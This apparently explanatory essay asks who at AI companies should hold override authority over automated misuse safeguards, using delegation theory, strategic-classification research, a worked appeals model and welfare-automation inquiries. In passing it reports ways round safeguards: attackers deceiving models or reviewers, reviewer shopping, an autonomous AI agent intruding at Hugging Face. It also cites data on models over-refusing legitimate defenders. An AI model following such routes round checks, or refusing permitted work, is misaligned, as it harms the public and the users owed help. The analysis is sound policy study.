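# Who should hold override authority over automated AI misuse safeguards

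## Safeguards, overrides and the people who could hold the power

AI companies use automated safeguards to keep people from using their models to cause harm. A safeguard may block a single request, restrict an account, or ban it. It can wrongly stop a legitimate request or user (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). An override is an authorised person's decision to reverse or lift an automated decision in a particular case. Each company has to decide who holds this authority and how far it extends.

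A hospital group might hire a penetration tester, a specialist paid to attack a client's computers and report the weak points, and authorise her in writing to test its patient portal. She asks an AI model to help her check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the login page, and a safeguard blocks the request. She sends the authorisation letter to the AI company's support desk and asks for the block to be lifted. The letter is genuine, but the support agent has no quick way to verify it, and the help she wants is dual use because the same steps would help someone break into the portal.

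The tester is invented, but real users have been in much the same position. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, the coding tool of the AI company Anthropic, about some new configuration options in a common programming utility. Helton got an error message with a link to an application form, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later. A user in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, had less luck. That user reached Anthropic's model through Cursor, so Anthropic told the user to ask Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on the exemption and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

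The tester and these users may not have been asking for an exception to the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows security testing with the system owner's authorisation and states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who was blocked while looking for vulnerabilities in his own project, which the policy also allows, and who finished the job with a different company's model. In cases like these, an override would allow work that the written policy permits but the automated safeguard wrongly blocked.

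### The layers of safeguard

The support agent's first job is to find out what stopped the tester, because four different things could have.

The model itself may have refused. Developers train models to turn down requests that look like attacks, and a model produces these refusals the same way it produces any other answer, so an agent has no separate setting to turn off. The tester can reword the request or give more context, but a lasting fix requires retraining the model.

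Giving more context may even make refusals more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 legitimate prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems in a US college competition, and counted how often three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help. The overall rate was 12.2 percent. Prompts that mentioned authorisation ("I'm on the blue team", for example) were refused 21.8 percent of the time, against 11.6 percent for the rest. When the researchers removed the mention and left the task unchanged, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. The rate was 50 percent for prompts that had both a mention of authorisation and a word like "exploit", but that figure deserves less weight because the published percentages imply a group of only about ten prompts. Newer models may also behave differently, but one of the researchers' explanations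 would apply to any model: attackers so often pose as authorised researchers that the claim itself has become a warning sign.

A second possibility is a classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse and triggers a block above a set score. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, the classifier can stop an answer before it starts or partway through, and the response then carries a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can send the same request to another model, or have Anthropic's system do so automatically. In some categories a less capable model then answers, and in others the block stands. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber label. It also charges customers for requests blocked at the outset in three categories where it measures few false positives. Cyber is not one of them,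 which suggests Anthropic knows that wrong blocks on security work are fairly common.

The tester may also be blocked because she is in the wrong access tier for her work. A company may apply looser safeguards to users it has vetted, as Anthropic does under its *Cyber Verification Program*, but users must apply and provide evidence to qualify. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic's e-mail to a successful applicant, says that dual-use security work "will no longer be blocked by default" on the approved account. The other layers still apply, and Anthropic tells approved users to expect some model refusals and classifier blocks even on work that their tier allows.

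Finally, the company may have banned the account. The affected person can then appeal in the ordinary sense, by asking somebody to look at the decision again. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs the banned user to log in and fill out a form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. A member whose whole organisation is on hold can click a button to request a review. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation numbers, a description of how the person was using the service, and any dates when an intruder might have controlled the account. A ban is technically the easiest of the four to reverse, since restoring an account doesn't change the model. It also needs the most investigation, because the reviewer has to judge a history of use rather than a single request, as with a block.

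### Three powers under one name

When the tester asks for an override, she could be asking for any of three powers, and they differ a great deal in reach.

The smallest override power is the power to reverse one decision. The agent lets this request through, and the same safeguard still applies to the next one. If the letter was forged, the company has helped an attacker once.

A standing exemption is an override granted in advance to a vetted user or organisation for a defined kind of work. The tester would no longer have to ask each time, and nobody would have to judge her requests under pressure. But if the company vetted the wrong person, or if a thief later takes over the right person's account, every request the exemption covers goes through until somebody notices.

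The largest power is to change the rule or the threshold for everyone. If the company raises the score at which the classifier blocks, the tester gets her answer, but so do other users with similar scores, including attackers. With a given classifier, the company can reduce wrong blocks only by letting more misuse through, or the reverse. It needs a better classifier to reduce both. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* invites users to report wrong blocks and explains that the reports help the company narrow its safeguards. Anthropic describes similar work to reduce false positives in the safeguards of its Fable models. An employee can make such a change for everyone without ever seeing the tester's letter.

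In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, needed someone to let one batch of requests through AI providers' safeguards, but it got a standing exemption from one provider afterwards instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems, and its responders wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The responders instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. The intruder was later found to be an agent built with OpenAI's technology. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme,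 a standing exemption that may well help in future incidents.

### Who could hold them

Support staff are the obvious candidates because they hear about the problem first, there are many of them, and they could act within minutes. But an impostor would also approach them first and try social engineering, which means deceiving or pressing an authorised person into granting access or an exception. Specialist reviewers, such as the Safeguards team that handles Anthropic's account appeals, know what an attack looks like and can check a tester's story against the record, but there are fewer of them and they take longer. A company could go further and require two authorised senior staff to approve each override. This would make it harder for an impostor to succeed, but testers would have to wait for both approvals.

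Outside the company, the customer's administrators know things that no support agent can. If the tester works for a security firm, her administrator knows who she is and what contract she is working on. Anthropic already lets administrators at large customers choose which employees use an approved tier. Bianco (2026) goes much further in *The safety penalty*, written for the security research group Cisco Talos. He argues that a team defending a network should have the final say over what its AI may do, because each refusal during an attack delays the defenders but not the attacker. But criminals can also be customers and appoint administrators.

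An outside body, such as a court, an ombudsman or an independent panel, would have no sales to protect or embarrassment to avoid. Most such bodies take weeks or months to decide, so they are better suited to reviewing bans than blocked requests. Governments already have some role. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government, and under its *Usage Policy* it may write contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers.

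The last option is to give no one override authority. Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, regardless of how thoroughly a user has been vetted. An impostor can't get around such a rule by deceiving whoever grants exceptions, but a legitimate user can't request an exception either.

A company can divide override authority among several groups. For example, support staff could reverse individual minor blocks, specialists could decide on exemptions, and the team that builds the classifier could keep control of its thresholds.

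### From caseworkers to system designers

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied frontline staff, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal directly with the people their decisions affect. These workers have discretion, meaning they can choose between outcomes in a case instead of applying a fixed result. Lipsky argued that their daily choices and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended. Chang and Brewer (2022) trace the idea to the late 1960s and point to the paradox that these workers exercise judgement even though dense rules and clients' demands constrain them.

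The case for leaving them that judgement is that rules are always incomplete. Davy argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that an assessor without discretion can respond only to what the tool allows, whatever they find when they meet the person. But Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) note in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* that frontline workers bring their own assumptions, so what a claimant receives can depend on which adviser they happen to meet.

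Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed two Dutch agencies as computers took over their casework. Officials at the student grants agency once knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university without help. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an officer could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student lodged an objection. Later, students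 began entering the data themselves, and the clerks started to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three stages:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
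| Legal rules | Open, ample discretion | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion for those who carry them out |

Speeding fines were the other example. A Dutch police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras and computers produced fixed fines. A driver could still appeal to the prosecutor, but the law no longer permitted a reduction for a missing sign, so nobody held that override.

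According to Bovens and Zouridis, the system designers still had discretion in both agencies. The lawyers and programmers who turn a statute into a decision tree must define its vague terms, and each definition settles thousands of cases at once. The designers of the student grants system built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that a court later rejected. To check this power, Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses for cases the rules did not foresee, a right to have a staff member assess one's situation, and publication of the decision trees. They do not simply want the old officials back. Research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose when software supported them fully, and that most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. On that evidence, the halfway stage, in which a person is nominally in charge of a computer's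 proposal, may be the worst of the three. The evidence comes from large agencies with routine cases, and they leave open whether it applies to less routine work.

AI companies block requests at the system level. A classifier scores the tester's request, typically without any employee seeing it, and the people who trained the classifier and set its threshold hold the discretion. Support agents resemble the help-desk staff whom Bovens and Zouridis describe as interfaces between the public and the system. Giving those agents an override would restore some street-level discretion, including the chance that two testers with the same letter get different answers.

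### Where the comparison with welfare breaks down

A wrong welfare decision mostly harms the applicant. If an assessment tool gives an older person too little home care, that person knows it and can complain. But a wrongly lifted misuse safeguard can harm people who had no part in the exchange. If the tester's letter had been forged, the agent's mistake would have harmed the hospital's patients, who would never have learned that there was a decision to appeal.

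Some of the applicants are also adversaries. Welfare agencies face fraud too, but an AI company has to expect people who study its safeguards for a living. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work, which has left the companies wary of loosening any safeguards. This changes what counts as a fair procedure. Considine and colleagues criticise Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued welfare debts automatically, for making recipients prove that they did not owe the money, but an AI company has a better reason to make testers prove who they are. The Dutch remedy of publishing a decision tree, which helps students check their grants, is also riskier here because attackers could use a published threshold to stay just under it.

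The contrast is one of degree, because speed limits protect other people on the road and a wrongly cancelled fine can have victims too. A wrongly kept safeguard can also harm third parties, as it might have at Hugging Face, where the responders were trying to establish what an intruder had taken. How much harm a safeguard prevents depends partly on what an attacker could do without the company's model. Bianco believes that freely downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If so, refusing an attacker posing as a tester prevents little harm, while refusing a real tester does as much harm as ever. AI companies that restrict access to their most advanced models are acting on the opposite belief, that those models would give an attacker help he could not get from a downloadable one.

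## Theory: when an exception beats a rule, and what lying applicants change

The best-known argument for overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared trained professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very likely go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should disregard the formula, even if it usually predicts the professor's evenings better than she does, because it has no input for broken legs.

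The penetration tester's authorisation is a fact of this kind. The classifier scores only the text of her request, and no amount of training would let a classifier work out from that text whether the hospital hired her. A person can learn this decisive fact by phoning the hospital.

Most of Meehl's book counts against the professionals, though. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a page of extracts, gives his tally of 16 to 20 studies. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professional or better. In a 1996 preface he added a later review of 136 studies, at most 5 percent of which favoured the professional's informal judgement. One early study concerned a decision much like lifting a ban. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each prisoner.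 His count was right in 69 percent of the cases where it predicted failure on parole, compared with 30 and 51 percent for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists did slightly better at predicting success, but they could set doubtful cases aside.

Another study tested something close to an override. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students, and when they knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the formula alone. The difference was only borderline significant, and the weaker counsellors did improve when they had the formula. Still, the counsellors seem to have made exceptions that weren't warranted.

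These counsellors were weighing impressions from an interview of an hour or less, not checking a fact as one could by phoning a hospital about a contract. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against overriding on a hunch than against overriding on a verified fact. This suggests giving the authority to whoever can establish the fact, such as a specialist with time to phone the hospital or an administrator who signed the contract. A support agent who has only read the letter doesn't yet know whether its claim is true.

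### Rules, standards and noise

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) gives a different reason to limit case-by-case judgement, which is its cost. In his definition, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, so rules make more sense the more often the same situation comes up.

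A classifier's threshold works like a rule, and "lift the block if the work is authorised and defensive" is a standard. If thousands of students trigger the classifier with the same exercises from the same security course, having reviewers decide each case would be wasteful, and the people who build the classifier should fix it once instead. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are less common and vary more, so they are better suited to individual judgement.

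Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed the law should be. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. A user who complains that a safeguard is too blunt may therefore need a more detailed safeguard rather than someone who can overrule it.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein add an objection about consistency. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. When they had underwriters at an insurance company price identical cases, its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

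Noise is distinct from bias, which is the average error, and the two add up in a simple way if one measures error by its square:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Errors in opposite directions therefore don't cancel out. If one reviewer wrongly refuses a real tester and another wrongly admits an impostor, the company has made two mistakes, even if the reviewers' average strictness is perfect. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend written criteria, a fixed order for assessing each part of a case, and independent judgements that somebody then combines. An AI company could measure its noise cheaply by giving the same file to several reviewers without telling them. On this argument, override authority should go to a small group working from common criteria rather than to hundreds of support agents.

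Removing the reviewers would remove their noise, but perhaps not much of the error. A classifier that blocks every request containing the word "exploit" is consistent, but it wrongly blocks every honest tester who uses the word.

### How much to delegate

Economists have studied a version of the company's problem since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the late 1970s. A principal (here the company) has authority over a decision, and an agent (here a support agent or reviewer) knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent according to how each decision turns out, but she can restrict the options and let him choose among those that remain. Holmström worked out when the best restriction is a single unbroken range of options. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, summarises his other main result, that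 the agent should have more discretion the more closely his preferences match the principal's. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) likewise finds that a single range is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

A standard textbook case shows how this works. Suppose every applicant deserves some level of access between 0 and 100, all levels are equally likely, and only the support agent can see the right one. Her employer rates her on customer satisfaction, so she always wants to grant 20 points more than the company would. If the company's loss grows with the square of the error, its best policy is to let her grant anything up to 80. She will then give most applicants 20 points too much, and the few who deserve more than 80 will get too little. The best cap falls by one point for each extra point she wants to add. If she wanted to add 50, the cap would be 50 and she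 would grant 50 to everybody, which the company could do without her.

Some agents want the same outcome whatever the facts are. A salesperson on commission may want every block on a big customer lifted, and so may the customer's administrator. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that letting such an agent choose from a permitted range is useless, because he picks the same option every time and so reveals nothing about the case. The paper instead examines veto arrangements, in which the agent proposes an option and the principal either accepts it or falls back on a default. Under such an arrangement, an AI company would let administrators and sales staff propose exemptions but have someone else decide.

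The options available to an agent also affect how hard the agent investigates. In Ball and Gao's (2024) model, the principal sometimes does best to forbid the intermediate decision that an uninformed agent would choose, because the agent then has more reason to find out the facts. If reviewers can always leave an account on limited access, some will do so without opening the file. Removing that option might make them read it, but an honest user would lose a useful compromise.

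All this concerns what the company permits on paper. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but if she knows nothing about the case she will usually do better to approve his proposal. Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns the facts, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate's proposal then goes through on his own knowledge alone with probability

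(1 − *E*) × *e*

If a senior reviewer has time to investigate one file in ten and the support agent understands eight in ten, the agent has real authority over 72 percent of cases, even if the reviewer has formal authority over all of them. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency make superiors more likely to approve without checking. In two-person approval, the second signature therefore adds little if the signer has forty other requests waiting.

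In the model, closer supervision also reduces the subordinate's effort. He investigates because he hopes to get his way, so the more often his superior overrules him, the less he investigates. He may even withhold what he knows if their aims differ enough. When several superiors share authority and each has a veto, proposals may fail more often, but under looser arrangements a subordinate can play them off against each other.

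Aghion and Tirole would have a principal delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to her agent, that she can trust him with, and that she has little experience of. They observe that companies tend to keep central control of decisions that affect people outside the division making them. Misuse safeguards exist mainly to protect outsiders, which counts against giving frontline staff the final say over serious cases. Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can reverse him later at some loss. For example, a support agent could restore an account at once and a specialist could check the decision the next day. This works tolerably well for accounts, because the specialist can close them again, but she can't take back an answer that explains how to break into a patient portal.

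The model also assumes that an uninformed superior gains, on average, by approving. When some applicants are impostors, she may do better to refuse any request she hasn't read. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) offers a sharper test for yes-or-no decisions like these, which is that the principal should delegate only if she would make the same choice as the agent after seeing what he sees. Xu also shows that keeping a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than using the algorithm alone when the human's preferences differ from the principal's. If a company's safeguards team would refuse cases that its support agents approve on the same evidence, the support agents shouldn't have override authority.

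### Applicants who lie

In delegation theory the agent may be biased but knows something true, whereas a reviewer who relies on a forged letter doesn't. Research on strategic classification deals with people who change what a decision-maker sees. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, and then the Contestant, who knows how it works, alters his input at some cost to get a better result. The Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original input, so it needs a classifier that still works after he has altered that input.

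Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from its decisions. Appeals also leak information. If a reviewer tells the tester that her letter failed because it didn't list the systems she may attack, she can get a proper one from the hospital, but a forger told the same thing can add a list in a minute. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming, which changes only how a person looks to the classifier, from improvement, which changes what the classifier is meant to detect. Advice on how to win an appeal, which researchers call recourse, is safe to give if following it requires improvement. An example is asking the hospital to confirm the contract through its own account.

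How many people will try to cheat depends on the price. In the account given by *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people manipulate their data as long as doing so costs less than the favourable result is worth to them. For an appeal with an uncertain result, one can write the condition as

*p* × *V* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the lie works, *V* is what the override is worth to the liar and *k* is the cost of telling it. A typed claim of authorisation costs nothing, so even a small *p* makes it worthwhile. A useful piece of evidence is cheap for an honest applicant to produce and expensive for a dishonest one.

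Most evidence takes honest applicants some effort to provide. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, point out that when an institution guards against gaming more cautiously, honest people who deserve a good result may face a higher bar. Even creditworthy borrowers open extra credit lines just to improve their scores. Campbell and colleagues may have found the same effect in AI models, which refused defenders more often when the defenders said they had authorisation. This research supports giving override authority to people who can get evidence from a source the applicant doesn't control, even if they are slower than the support desk.

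### A worked example

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a safeguard blocks 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are malicious and 98,000 legitimate. Only 5 percent of the legitimate users bother to appeal, but half of the malicious ones do. That makes 4,900 legitimate appeals and 1,000 malicious ones. Malicious users are therefore about 17 percent of the people appealing, though they were only 2 percent of the people blocked.

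A reviewer grants 80 percent of the legitimate appeals and 10 percent of the malicious ones, which gives 3,920 right reversals and 100 wrong ones. Compared with leaving every block in place, the appeals process pays if a wrong reversal costs less than about 39 times what a right one gains. This break-even ratio is the product of three others:

(98,000 / 2,000) × (5% / 50%) × (80% / 10%) = 49 × 0.1 × 8 ≈ 39

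The reviewer is eight times as likely to release a legitimate applicant as a malicious one, but malicious users are ten times as likely to apply. They therefore make up 2.5 percent of the people released, slightly more than their share of the people blocked. If every blocked legitimate user lost as much as those who appealed, the company would do better to lift all 100,000 blocks, which is worthwhile up to a ratio of 49. Appeals are the better policy only if the legitimate users who didn't appeal lost much less. At a ratio of 30, for instance, their losses would have to be less than about 60 percent as large. That seems plausible if most of them just reworded the request. Lifting every block would also attract new attackers, whom the example leaves out.

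Suppose each malicious user can try up to ten times, with a fresh and independent decision each time, while legitimate users still ask only once. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so about 651 of the 1,000 malicious users get through. The break-even ratio drops to about 6, even though reviewers still wrongly grant only one malicious appeal in ten. The overturn rate falls from 68 to 40 percent because reviewers now handle about 6,500 malicious appeals. A manager who watched only that rate might conclude that the reviewers had become stricter.

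Differences between reviewers can do similar damage in fewer attempts. Suppose nine reviewers each grant 2 percent of malicious appeals and a tenth grants 82 percent. The average is still 10 percent. If the company assigns each case at random and allows one attempt, 100 malicious users get through, as before. An applicant who can choose the reviewer succeeds 82 percent of the time. One who can't tell the reviewers apart but can appeal to each one once succeeds 85 percent of the time.

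| Arrangement | Legitimate users released | Malicious users released | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision each | 3,920 | 100 | 39 |
| Malicious users try up to ten times | 3,920 | 651 | 6.0 |
| Malicious users choose the lenient reviewer | 3,920 | 820 | 4.8 |
| Malicious users see all ten reviewers | 3,920 | 850 | 4.6 |

A single binding case record, combined with random assignment of reviewers, largely prevents applicants from shopping for a lenient reviewer. Every request from the same applicant about the same block goes into one file, every reviewer sees the earlier decisions and the reasons for them, and a refusal stands unless the applicant brings new evidence. Outcomes are still unfair because reviewers judge similar cases differently, but a lying applicant gets only one chance of being assigned a lenient reviewer.

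The record also causes wrong refusals to persist. In the first round the reviewer turned away 980 legitimate users and 900 malicious ones. If everyone in that group got a second independent review at the same rates, 784 more legitimate users and 90 more malicious ones would get through, so a second review is worthwhile if a wrong reversal does less than about 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. A third review would let through another 157 legitimate users and 81 malicious ones, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 2, because each round leaves a higher proportion of malicious users among those still refused. One further review may be justified for low-risk work, but an open-ended right to ask again is hard to defend.

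These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If 10 percent of malicious users have a forgery good enough to fool any reviewer and the rest have nothing, then 100 get through no matter how often they all try. Real reviewers probably fall between these two cases. The record depends on the company recognising returning applicants. An attacker who opens ten accounts under ten names gets ten files, so without an identity check the record mostly constrains honest people.

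The break-even ratio also relies on the average harm from a wrong reversal, which a few terrible cases can dominate. If 99 of the 100 wrong reversals did no harm and the last did 10,000 times as much harm as a right reversal does good, the average would be 100 times, well above the break-even ratio of 39. An appeals process that makes sense for ordinary security testing could therefore do more harm than good for work on dangerous pathogens, even with the same reviewers and error rates.

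## Inquiries into welfare and fraud systems that took decisions away from staff

In the worked example, a reviewer reads every appeal and can act on it. Staff lacked that power at a crucial step in four government schemes: Robodebt in Australia, the MiDAS fraud system in Michigan, the recovery of childcare benefit in the Netherlands, and a British check on child benefit in 2025. Many thousands of people lost money they were entitled to. Because something else had also gone wrong in every scheme, the official findings give less clear support than one might expect to the usual lesson that caseworkers should have kept their discretion.

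### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' declared incomes with tax records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year compliance officers took the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if the figures still didn't match, required employers to supply detailed pay records. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after these checks. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces this account from the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme.

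From 2015 the department instead took the employer's figure as correct and left the recipient to disprove it. If she didn't reply, or just confirmed the total, the department spread her pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. Her job ends, and she claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Suppose also that recipients can earn $150 a fortnight freely and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, so the calculation runs:

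averaged income = $13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $2,275

With the 10 percent penalty that the department could add, averaging puts her debt at $2,502.50, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

The student would need payslips from up to five years earlier to clear herself, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

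Some staff objected early. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable, and that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, expressed reservations about the scheme in 2014, when it was still a proposal. Collins told the commission that a deputy secretary, who has since died, repeatedly threatened her job. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government, alleging that it mistreated her after she raised concerns (Neilson, 2026, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*).

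In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had also objected. In late 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

The scheme ended in November 2019. It had unlawfully claimed $2 billion from 433,000 people, according to The Canberra Times. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle a class action, according to The New Daily (2024). A later conduct inquiry found that the department's former head had committed 12 breaches, including an inadequate response to whistleblowers. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the government reduced every debt based even partly on averaging to zero, and that the commission found the scheme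 inaccurate and unlawful. Because the government cancelled these debts whether or not the person had been overpaid, the cancellations can't be used to calculate an error rate.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including real consultation with frontline staff, a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a body to audit such systems. None of the 57 would expressly give a caseworker the power to cancel a debt.

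### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in October 2013 to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. Staff had previously made the fraud findings. A state report described the system as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), and for almost two years the agency could find someone guilty of fraud without an employee having looked at the case.

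The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from a state review described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. That review left out more than half the flagged cases. The agency then started on about 28,000 more, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5 percent for those it had reviewed by May. If that rate held for the whole second batch, and the batches didn't overlap, about two-thirds of the fraud findings were wrong, which is still a terrible record but much less extreme than 93 percent.

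Bad data was partly to blame. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records that often led the agency to accuse people without all the information it needed. The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a fund made up mostly of fraud fines had grown from $3.1 million to $155 million since 2011, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget.

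Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually required employees to review fraud findings before it issued them. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had seized their money before giving them a fair chance to answer the accusation. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement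 that year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials lost their discretion because of an interpretation of the law. Parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office checked their claims afterwards. A family might receive €10,000 and have to pay another €2,000 towards the nursery from its own money. If it could prove only €1,700 of that €2,000, the "all-or-nothing" approach required it to repay the entire €10,000. Under this interpretation, an official who could see that the parents had made an honest mistake could not lawfully reclaim less.

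The law also lacked the general hardship clause that Bovens and Zouridis had proposed, which would have let officials depart from a rule when the result was plainly unfair. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made people repay their benefits in full, sometimes over minor mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

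Outside review of these decisions made no difference for years. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The inquiry also blamed parliament for passing poor laws and then failing to correct them. An independent reviewer who applies the same rule as the original official will usually reach the same result.

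Individual treatment returned when the rule of all-or-nothing recovery changed. The Dutch House of Representatives' report *Unprecedented injustice* covers the government's decision to switch to proportionate repayment and the Council of State's October 2019 rulings, in which the court abandoned its earlier reading of the rule. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020.

The government may then have compensated too many people. It had expected to compensate several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received €30,000 or more each. Unnamed sources cited by NL Times (2026) said that at least 20,000 of these people weren't victims, and that senior officials and politicians had repeatedly ignored internal warnings. If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to people who weren't victims.

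### Child benefit and flight records

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, some of whom move abroad and keep claiming. In 2024 it ran a pilot that used flight records to find them. The records could include cancelled trips and miss returns by ferry, so experienced staff first checked PAYE, the payroll tax system, for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This check removed about one in eight claimants from the list. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 while it investigated, and 61 percent turned out to be ineligible.

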